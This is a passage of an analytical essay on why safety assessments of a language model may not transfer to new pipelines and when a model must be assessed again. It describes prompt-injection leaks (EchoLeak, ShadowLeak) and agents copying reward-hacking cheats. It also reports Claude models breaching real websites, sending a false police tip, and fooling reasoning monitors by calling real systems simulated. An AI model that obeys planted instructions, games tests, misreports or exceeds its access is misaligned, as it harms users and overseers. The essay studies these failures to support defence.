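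Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have made it harder to succeed with a narrow trick. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helped. Their model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas when some of the training conversations included descriptions of tools, even though it never needed the tools.

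So a model's good behaviour can carry over to a new setting, and developers are learning how to make this more likely. But they can't yet tell from a test score whether it will.

### Capability and propensity transfer differently

The argument for transfer is stronger for some capability assessments than for propensity assessments. A success shows that a model can do something. A failure shows only that it did not succeed with the help it had. Assessors who want to know the limits of a model therefore try several scaffolds, good tools and many attempts, and report the best result:

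C = max score(s), over all the scaffolds *s* that the assessors tried

If the travel company's scaffold is no better than the best of these, the model should score no higher than about C with it. C is therefore a rough upper bound for weaker pipelines until somebody builds a better scaffold.

The bound is only as good as the effort behind it. Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a set of 50 difficult science questions, alone and in the scaffolds:

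| Arrangement | Science questions correct | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 62% | 2% |
| In ChemToolAgent | 68% | 20% |
| In Biomni | 70% | 24% |

An assessor who had tested only the bare model would have set the bound at 62%, and both scaffolds would have exceeded it. The differences are three and four questions, so they could be due to chance, but they illustrate how a weak test produces a bound that is too low.

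A pipeline with fewer tools usually makes a model less capable, but the model's propensity to misbehave may rise or fall. Suppose that the simulated refund desk let the model message the clerk and that the travel company's pipeline does not. The model can do less in the company's pipeline, but it may be more likely to pay without approval because it has no way to ask. Or it may refuse to pay anybody. The 99% from the original test is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in the company's pipeline. Map-reduce had opposite effects on Claude and Llama, even though both were given the same questions in the same scaffold.

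Assessors can reduce this problem by searching for the conditions in which a model behaves worst. The worst rate they find then works a little like C, since the model will probably not behave as badly in an ordinary pipeline as in one designed to bring out bad behaviour. But an ordinary pipeline can also make a model behave worse by accident. DrugAgent's builders wanted a tool for drug discovery, and presumably did not mean to make GPT-5.2 more willing to help with harmful chemistry.

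Many tests also measure willingness and ability together. In the chemistry study, an answer counted as harmful only if the model complied and the answer was substantive. A scaffold could raise the count by weakening a model's refusals or by improving its chemistry. Lee and colleagues warn that if a model doesn't refuse and is harmless only because it makes technical errors, it is unlikely to stay harmless as models improve. A propensity result from such a test can therefore get worse in a new pipeline even if the model is no more willing than before.

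### The case for testing the model, and the case for testing the system

Kroll and colleagues would expect most of these findings. They write that treating a large model as a single component is a mistake because doing so hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions inside the model. They think much current work on AI safety, including alignment, benchmarks and filters, is based on a confusion between improving a component and making a system safe. They also object that this work pushes responsibility onto front-line developers and users.

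Engineers who build self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should behave properly, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. General-purpose models came with no such definition when public chatbots were still new. Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this made their safety impossible to evaluate in practice, because they had too many possible applications, each with its own risks. The travel company's domain might be refund requests in three languages, for bookings made in the past year, up to a fixed sum. Until somebody writes this down, the company can't compare it with what the developer tested, so nobody can say whether the assessment covered the new use.

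Khlaaf also separated alignment from safety. Alignment concerns whether a system does what people want, or in engineering terms, whether it meets its requirements. Safety concerns whether the system causes harm, which it can do even while doing exactly what people wanted. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that US health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. The model underestimated Black patients' needs because their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this.

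There are still good reasons to test models on their own. The most practical is that a shared test saves a lot of work. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, whatever pipeline it is in. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, a tester needs about 3,000 runs. A developer can do these runs once, but 1,000 companies testing separately would need about 3 million between them.

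Many of those companies would not do their own assessments, so without the developer's they would probably have none. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without checking them on their own patients, and hospitals have more reason and more expertise to run such checks than most businesses.

Developers can also correct the problems they find. A company that discovers a tendency to blackmail in its own pipeline can change the instructions or remove a tool, but it usually can't retrain the model. Anthropic discovered the tendency in artificial scenarios and changed its training, so every company that uses a later Claude model benefits. A standard test also lets buyers compare models on the same questions under the same conditions, whereas it is hard to tell which model is better from two pipelines that differ in many ways.

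This argument applies to dangers that appear in many pipelines. It doesn't support using a single safety score to justify deploying a model anywhere. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score across four benchmarks at 0.25, where 1 is perfect, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. The study also found that the choice of benchmark explained about 33 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold. A developer's score for bias is therefore poor evidence about flattery, even without a scaffold.

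The two kinds of test are more useful together than either is alone. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the complete system and keeping the bare model as a reference. If the operators of DrugAgent had measured only their own system, they would have seen that it answered 72% of the harmful requests, but not whether the model or the scaffold was the cause. If they also knew that GPT-5.2 alone answered 2%, they would know to start with the scaffold. If both figures had been 72%, it would have been better to start by trying a different model.

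A bad result on the model alone is also more useful than a good one, because the next user learns what to look for. The model may not misbehave in every pipeline, as Llama 4's improvement under map-reduce shows. A good result provides no such guidance, because the new pipeline may have dangers that nobody has tested for.

### Where flight software is a poor comparison

An inertial reference system and a language model are very different components, and some of the differences favour the model.

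A model has no full specification, which makes it hard to apply the definition of component failure used so far. Engineers could have stated the condition that Ariane 5 violated in a line or two, as a limit on one number. Anthropic's long document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, describes how Claude should behave and why, but Kutasov and colleagues accept that they can't list every situation in which Claude might do something harmful. When GPT-5.2 helped with a harmful request inside DrugAgent, it clearly did something undesirable, but to say that it failed, an investigator would need a written requirement that covered its behaviour under those instructions. The model failed if it was required never to give such help, but not if the requirement covered only direct conversations.

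A model's answers to the same request can also vary, but Flight 501's software stopped in the same way when engineers replayed the trajectory on the ground. A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, which is why Lee and colleagues sent each request three times. Developers can often reduce this randomness, but users cannot do so with GPT-5.2, for example. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs on a particular input, an investigator would need about 300 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior again. One successful test run is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for conventional software. On the other hand, two copies of a model may not make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas the two inertial units did.

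The most important difference is that a model may respond sensibly to something new. The Ariane software had no instructions for an oversized number, so it shut down. A language model that receives a complaint unlike any in its tests may still understand it, or ask the clerk. Training Claude to give ethical advice in conversation also made it behave better in a very different situation, when it had tools and had to act for itself. No flight program could generalize in this way. A gap in the assessment is therefore less alarming for a model than it was for Ariane 5, where a large enough value outside the tested range was certain to cause a failure. But it is harder to predict what a model will do in the gap. Nobody could have calculated that DrugAgent would add 70 points and STELLA none, whereas an engineer with Ariane 5's trajectory could have calculated when its software would stop.

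Testing a new pipeline is usually cheap compared with testing a launcher. By the author's count, the plain requests in the chemistry study required 3,600 answers, from four models tested alone and in five scaffolds. The Ariane project would have needed a turntable and artificial sensor signals to test a single component on the new trajectory. Pipeline tests can still be expensive, and Lee and colleagues ran their most demanding one only once because of the cost. Unlike a launcher, a model can also be run silently, with nobody acting on its output. While the new sepsis model was sending alerts at the four health systems, the old one kept scoring the same patients in the background, and nobody acted on its results. A travel company could similarly let the model propose refunds for a month while clerks went on making the decisions.

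Many of a model's mistakes are recoverable too. A company can reclaim a wrong refund or apologize for a rude email, and a clerk who notices an error can prevent more like it. This is a good reason not to hold every chatbot to the standards of spaceflight, but it applies less well to a pipeline that gives out dangerous chemical information or misses a dying patient. Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. While a launcher that goes off course is obvious, slightly worse decisions by a model in a new hospital may go unnoticed for years.

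People may not run a test even when it is easy. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan team published its results, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original sepsis model, according to Epic's figures. Each could have checked the model against its own patients' records.

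## Harm from AI pipelines whose parts each work as intended

The scientific scaffolds changed how a single model answered. In other pipelines, the harm comes from interactions between parts, but few published AI cases are clear examples. Researchers have demonstrated one possible example in a commercial product and produced another in experiments. A third rests mostly on arithmetic, supported by measurements of how often models share errors. Only the last case below, a set of unintended actions by Anthropic's Claude, consists of real incidents.

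### An assistant that can leak what it reads

An office assistant can leak private data if it combines three ordinary abilities. It reads the user's private files, it reads text written by outsiders, and some part of the system can send data out. An outsider can then email the user a message that contains instructions for the assistant. If the model follows them, it gathers private information and the system delivers it to the outsider. Any two of the abilities are much less dangerous without the third:

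| What the assistant has | What a hostile email could achieve |
|---|---|
| Private files and outside email, but no way to send data | Misleading answers, but no leak |
| Private files and a way to send data, but no outside email | Nothing, because the assistant never reads it |
| Outside email and a way to send data, but no private files | A leak of nothing confidential |
| All three | A leak of private data |

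The model receives the user's question, the files and the outsider's email together as text, and any of that text can act as an instruction.

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found this combination in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the employee did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question for which it retrieved the hostile email. Data could leave because the program that displayed Copilot's answers loaded pictures automatically, and a request for a picture can carry text to whoever receives it. Someone who checked Copilot's list of tools would have missed this route, since Copilot could not send email and none of its other tools could send data out.

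Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, a month before the researchers published it, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. It was therefore a hazard in a product in use rather than an accident.

The functions that made the leak possible worked as documented. Copilot was supposed to retrieve emails and read files, and the display program was supposed to show pictures. It is harder to judge whether Microsoft's safeguards worked as intended. One filter looked for hostile instructions in incoming text, and another removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Both missed what they were meant to catch. They failed if their specifications required them to stop every attack, but they may have worked as specified if they only had to catch particular patterns. A third safeguard allowed pictures to load only from a list of approved addresses. It followed the list, but one approved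 Microsoft service would forward requests to an unapproved address.

EchoLeak was clearly a failure of the system as a whole, since no sensible specification for an office assistant would let a stranger read the company's files, and the designers did not intend it. It is a mixed case because at least one step came from parts that worked, while others probably depended on a filter failing.

A company can prevent such leaks by removing one of the three abilities, but each is useful. An assistant that ignores outside email, for example, cannot summarize an inbox. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though Copilot then misses some relevant information. Filters let a company keep all three abilities, but to keep the assistant safe they must recognize hostile instructions in ordinary prose, which can take almost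 any form.

A second product, ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, had the same combination, as it could read a Gmail inbox and browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which researchers sent a hostile email to an account connected to the tool. The leak succeeded in all of their repeated tests. The service's own computers sent the data out, so the victim's employer might have had no record of the leak.

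### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

A model can also behave differently because of what other models have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single session of a language model with tools for reading files, writing code and running tests.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An agent that could not complete the task was to write "ABORT" and explain why. Some agents cheated instead, for example by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

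Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams of four and 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A program marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. Honest solutions always failed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

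That comparison has a weakness, because a cheat was more likely to appear in the record if the problem was easy to cheat on. Vaid planted the cheats in later experiments, which rules out this explanation. The table gives the share of agents who cheated in one of those experiments.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
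| GPT-5.6-Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Without a cheat in view, GPT-4.1 looks slightly more trustworthy than GPT-5.6-Terra. With one in view, it cheated far more often.

The 44% for GPT-5.6-Luna is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid found that a single sentence, which only the teams had received, explained the gap. It told agents that a submission would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of the lone agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it. Part of the apparent group influence therefore came from an instruction that an assessor could have tested on a single agent.

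An assessment of single agents under the original instructions would have found the 7% cheating rate. At that rate, the chance that at least one agent in a team of 16 cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If the other 15 see the cheat accepted and copy it at the rate Vaid measured, about 14 of them will cheat in the next round. Someone planning the team from the 7% alone might expect only about one cheater, few enough for occasional inspections to deal with. This is a rough illustration because it combines figures from different experiments.

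Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation by the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" This definition allows the input to include a teammate's accepted cheat, but an assessor has to think of including it. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The reviewer worked almost perfectly, but the record still showed agents a method that got past the faulty test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

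Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already listed the cheat as accepted.

By the usual standard these were component failures. Each cheating agent broke a written rule, and one test was faulty. But the labelling program met its specification, which was to accept whatever passed. The outcome is closer to Perrow's kind of system accident, in which several failures combine, than to Leveson's. However, how often the agents failed depended on what the rest of the pipeline gave them.

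Cheating did not always last. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6-Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results also depended on small details such as who wrote the cheat. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes, however, that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments show that this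 kind of spread is possible with released models, but not how common it is in companies that use teams of agents.

### A checker that makes the same mistakes

Many pipelines use a second model to check the first. Suppose that the model at the travel company's refund desk makes the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and that a checking model would also be wrong in 5%. A wrong decision gets through only if both are wrong:

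P(both wrong) = P(model wrong) × P(checker wrong, given that the model is wrong)

If the errors are independent, the second probability is also 5%, and the product is 0.25%. If the checker tends to go wrong on the same cases, the second probability is higher, although the checker's overall error rate is still 5%. For 10,000 decisions, each either to pay or to refuse, the results are:

| Share of the model's errors that the checker also makes | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Shared errors as a share of all cases with an error |
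|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 33% |
| 100% (an exact copy) | 500 | 0 | 100% |

The last column follows a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose also that each component's specification allows it to be wrong in 5% of decisions, and that the company will tolerate 50 wrong decisions in 10,000. Both components meet their specifications in every row, but the system meets the company's requirement only in the first row. This example is invented, but it is the clearest interaction accident in the section. An exact copy of a component adds no protection, as with the identical software in Ariane 5's back-up unit.

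Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to benchmark questions. When two models from Meta, one based on the other, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. A pipeline that raised an alarm when these two models' answers differed would have caught only about 13 in every 10,000 of the cases where both were wrong.

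That pair was an extreme case, which the study singled out as unexpected. The percentages also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the share in the first column of the table. Still, buying the checker from a different company evidently does not guarantee different mistakes. The study also found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. Upgrading both models may therefore reduce the errors each makes, but could increase the share of remaining errors that the checker misses. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer pairs may differ.

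Models can also agree for a harmless reason. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions wrong. If every model had been wrong 80% of the time and their errors had been independent, one would expect only about three such questions. But on some of the questions where nearly all the models chose the same answer, the test was flawed.

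Agents that run on the same model also don't always make the same errors. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, the same model as the agents that cheated, and it recognized almost every cheat. The model seems to be better at recognizing forbidden code in another agent's work than at not writing it. This result is less reassuring about mistakes of understanding, because if a model misreads a refund rule, a second copy will probably misread it too.

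A checker can also fail by relying on the first model's account of events. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the systems were simulated. Anthropic later tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning on the record of this incident. The monitors would have missed it because they accepted the claim that the systems were simulated.

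### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious incidents. They fall into four groups:

- using a basic flaw in a website's software to run commands on its server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token
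- using services that shorten web addresses to avoid a limit in Claude's own tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organizations involved and left out some details to protect them.

Most of these incidents began when Claude could not complete an ordinary task as instructed, according to Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서*, a Korean summary of the report. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, needed a scientific tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, the model used a flaw in the site's software to run its calculation there. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about a murder. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's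 *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

One can blame the model for these incidents, because all four groups show what Anthropic calls "persistence", a model's habit of working around an obstacle when it should stop. The habit also appeared when Anthropic's staff used Claude for their own work, so it was not limited to the tests. According to Anthropic, such habits can arise because training sometimes rewards a model for finding a loophole, and the model then looks for loopholes elsewhere.

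One can also blame the live internet connection, without which a test could not have affected anybody's website. Anthropic allowed it because tests of how well a model finds obscure information are hard to simulate offline, and because developers have to run them in the same way to compare results. But Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to occur.

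The third possibility is that the harm required both the model's persistence and its internet connection. A persistent model can only fail its task if it has no connection, and a model that stops at an obstacle can use the internet safely. The instructions also contributed. Park reports that Anthropic thinks some incidents might not have happened if the tasks had stated which sites and actions were allowed.

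The three standards help but do not settle the matter. The connection worked as specified. The evaluations as a whole did not meet any reasonable requirement, since a test should not send false information to the police, and Anthropic did not intend them to do so. Whether Claude met its own specification depends on the incident. If a task does not mention limits, a model that shortens a web address has arguably broken no rule, and the fetching tool's limit may have looked like a technical nuisance. An invented murder tip is much harder to excuse on the ground that the task did not forbid it, because that excuse repeats the sceptic's trick of writing a specification so narrow that nothing can fail.

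The four cybersecurity incidents provide better evidence of how much the model contributes, because Anthropic investigated them with experiments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet because Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other. The instructions told Claude that it was offline. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then reran the models from points in the original records with changed evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the evidence made a simulation less likely, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorized the attack.

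Anthropic also recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test for several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The test environment was the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic also believes that the original incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The model's behavior and the poor isolation may both have been necessary causes, in which case fixing either would have prevented the incidents.

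The combination most accurately describes how the harm in the October incidents came about, but the model seems to deserve most of the blame. An isolated test environment protects outsiders only during tests, and customers connect Claude to the internet because they want it to use real websites. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring, but this cannot be a lasting remedy for customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, which blocks a model that tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. It would not obviously have helped in the October incidents, where the access was intentional.

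### Are these old faults under a new name?

A critic could say that these cases don't need the vocabulary of spacecraft accidents, and that talking about interactions mainly gives developers an excuse. Reddy and Gujral match each step of EchoLeak to established lists of security weaknesses and controls, including the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as an ordinary security flaw and fixed it. Vaid's agents broke a written rule, so the critic would call the agents themselves faulty. Anthropic first blamed how its tests were run, then looked more closely and found serious faults in its models.

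Much of this is right. None of the real or experimental cases is as clear an example as the cars on the ferry, and in most of them some part broke a rule or missed something it should have caught. Anthropic's change of mind is also a good reason to examine each component thoroughly before concluding that none failed.

But repairing the faulty part does not always remove the hazard. Microsoft's repair to Copilot did not protect ChatGPT's research tool, which had different parts but the same three abilities. An engineer looking for that combination could have suspected both products without knowing of any particular flaw. Least privilege is a rule about how parts fit together, so the critic's example supports looking at the whole system. The refund example has no faulty part to repair, because the model and its checker both meet their accuracy specifications. The company would have to measure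 how often they are wrong together.

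## When a model must be assessed again, and how

A company that moves an assessed model into a new pipeline can truthfully say the model has not changed. Whether anyone must test it again depends on what the rules count as a change. The European Union's AI Act regulates both AI models and the systems that companies build with them. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail for developers of the most advanced models.

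### The Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety rules for "systemic" risks, chiefly loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

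Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and the signatory's assumptions about how others will build the model into their systems. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted something similar from equipment suppliers.

If a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation no longer holds, it must update the report and repeat the outdated parts of the assessment. Samwald and colleagues' examples include access to additional tools and a material change in the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems". A new pipeline can therefore require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. But most pipelines belong to the developer's customers, so the developer may not know when they change.

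A signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. (An earlier draft called such models "safely derived".) *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about these rules, gives the example of a developer releasing Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three sizes of Claude, together. The safety case for Opus, the largest, could also cover the smaller ones if they had similar safeguards. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions:

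- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- Its benchmark scores are no higher than the older model's, apart from small increases that do not affect the risk.
- It has no known difference in its tools, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions does not need outside evaluators, for example. Showing that the weights are the same is not enough, because the conditions compare versions, and Samwald and colleagues count a model with different tools as a different version.

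The older model must normally have gone through a full assessment. However, a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without one, if the developer knows it well and has no other reason to doubt its safety. This exception resembles the argument from past use and has the same weakness. It probably matters less each year, because a new model qualifies only if it is no more capable than the old one in any way that affects the risk.

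### The AI Act

The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A high-risk system needs a new assessment if somebody changes it in a way that its original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects its compliance or intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example, so a new pipeline could also count.

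Most chatbots have had no such assessment, because they are not classed as high-risk. But under the amended law in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants' CVs. The company becomes the provider without altering the chatbot. It is less clear what happens if personnel staff have a chatbot for general office work and some start using it to compare candidates.

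Another of Schnurr's invented cases resembles the accidents in earlier sections. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. One estimates a patient's risk from surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it with, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it. None of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification in the legal sense, but the risk to patients may have changed.

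Schnurr wants the authorities to clarify who is responsible in such cases. The law firm Arthur Cox says that draft guidelines from the Commission extend the high-risk category to linked systems that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. That would help settle which chains the law covers, but not who must retest a chain after one vendor's update.

Separate guidelines cover companies that retrain a general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the modified model can count as new if the retraining used a third as much computing power as the original training. A new scaffold involves no training, so it could never meet this test, even if it changed the model's behaviour as much as DrugAgent changed GPT-5.2's.

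The high-risk duties do not yet apply because an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in its guide, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, that the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

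### Developers' own triggers

The leading developers also have their own safety frameworks. These define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). A developer with such a framework has most reason to retest when a model may have become more capable.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting better performance from a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, if those changes meant that earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably applied. Developers revise these documents often,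 so the details may have changed.

Signatories of the Code must also choose trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments. They can base the trigger points on time, training compute, stage of development, who can use the model or what it can access.

| Rule | Does a new pipeline with unchanged weights count? |
|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Yes, if it materially affects a systemic risk and the developer knows about it |
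| AI Act, system already high-risk | Yes, if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or purpose |
| AI Act, other systems | Only if it makes the system high-risk |
| EU guidelines on retrained models | No |
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | Not by itself |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Yes, if OpenAI makes a significant change to the deployment |

If a travel company started letting its customer service model pay refunds, none of these rules would clearly require a new assessment. Wrong refunds are not a systemic risk, and paying refunds is not among the Act's high-risk uses. The company would have to decide for itself what to test.

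### Hazard analysis applied to AI

Hazard analysis is one way to decide when a model must be assessed again. Mylius applied STPA, Leveson's method for finding unsafe commands and their causes, to an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so other models and a human auditor check its work. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) for this situation.

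Mylius treated the whole company as the system, including the staff who could shut the agent down. The analysis listed 18 hazards but followed only one, in which the agent sends confidential code outside the company. It then examined possible causes of four unsafe actions in detail. Several had little to do with the model's abilities:

- Managers might delay a shutdown because they wanted to finish urgent research, and security staff might lack the authority to insist.
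- The auditor might be open to persuasion by the agent.
- The software might assume that it had cleared the agent's memory when nothing checked that it had.

Mylius argues that a safety case would be stronger if it dealt with such factors. No test of the model alone could show whether the security staff had enough authority.

The study demonstrates the method but does not test it. The earlier sketch was not meant to be complete, so a full safety case might also have included the additional causes that the study found. Nobody analysed the same scenario with a different method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. The company was imaginary, so nobody could check whether the causes were real. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system, using information from its developers.

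The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from outside AI. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a few months' work, although Google judged the effect on incidents in hindsight.

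STPA could also reduce the work needed for later assessments. The analysis includes a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Mylius points out that engineers can use this diagram to see which commands a change affects. They would still have to notice the change and add it to the diagram.

Khlaaf had proposed a broader method in 2023. Assessors first define a system's operational design domain, then identify hazards and rate each by its severity and likelihood. Khlaaf recommended building on a US military standard for system safety. She considered FMEA, which lists the ways each part could fail, unsuitable for AI because engineers had designed it for random hardware faults. Rejecting FMEA goes a little too far, since it found hazards in the car study that STPA missed. But rating hazards within a defined use is helpful, because the same mistake by a model can be harmless in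 one pipeline and damaging in another.

### A refund assistant that starts to pay

Suppose the travel company has used a model as a customer-service assistant for a year. When a customer writes in, the model drafts one reply, and a clerk reads it before deciding whether to pay a refund. The company assessed the model in this role and was satisfied. It now wants the same model to approve refunds automatically. The table lists the conditions of use on which the original assessment was based, and the test needed when each one changes.

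| Condition of use | Changed? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the output | Yes, nobody reads it before payment | Run the pipeline on past cases without a clerk, and count the wrong decisions and their cost |
| The model answers once | Yes, customers can reply and argue | Hold long conversations in which a customer keeps pressing after a refusal |
| The model cannot pay | Yes, it can use a payment tool | Use dummy accounts to test limits, duplicate payments and what happens when the tool reports an error |
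| Customers write the input | No, but their words can now lead directly to a payment | Send false claims, forged receipts and emails with hidden instructions |

Customers still write the input, so a list of changes would leave out the last row. But a dishonest email used to reach a clerk, who could ignore the model's draft, and now it may lead straight to a payment.

Suppose that the model gives a wrong answer in 0.1% of cases, that the company handles a million cases a year, and that clerks catch 95% of the errors. The number that get through is

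1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50

Without the clerks, all 1,000 errors go uncorrected. The company's losses from errors could rise 20-fold even if the model is as accurate as before. The model has not failed if its specification allowed it to be wrong in 0.1% of cases.

To get back to 50 errors without a clerk, the company would need a model that is wrong in only 0.005% of cases. By the rule of 3, the company would have to run about 60,000 test cases without an error to be 95% confident that the model's error rate was that low. The present model would probably make about 60 errors in such a test.

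The 0.1% error rate may not last either. Suppose one false story always fools the model and appears in one case in 10,000. It then accounts for 100 of the 1,000 errors. If customers learn that the story works and it spreads to one case in 100, the total rises to about 10,900 errors. The clerks might have noticed the same story recurring, so removing them also removes a source of warnings.

Keeping the clerks is expensive, though. If each case takes a minute and a clerk costs £15 an hour, checking a million cases costs £250,000, or about £263 for each of the 950 errors caught. Even if a typical error costs less than that, having the clerks check only large refunds would be a better compromise than removing them. If large refunds made up 2% of cases, the checks would cost about £5,000, and the company could cap the payments the model makes by itself.

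### Who has the information, and who pays

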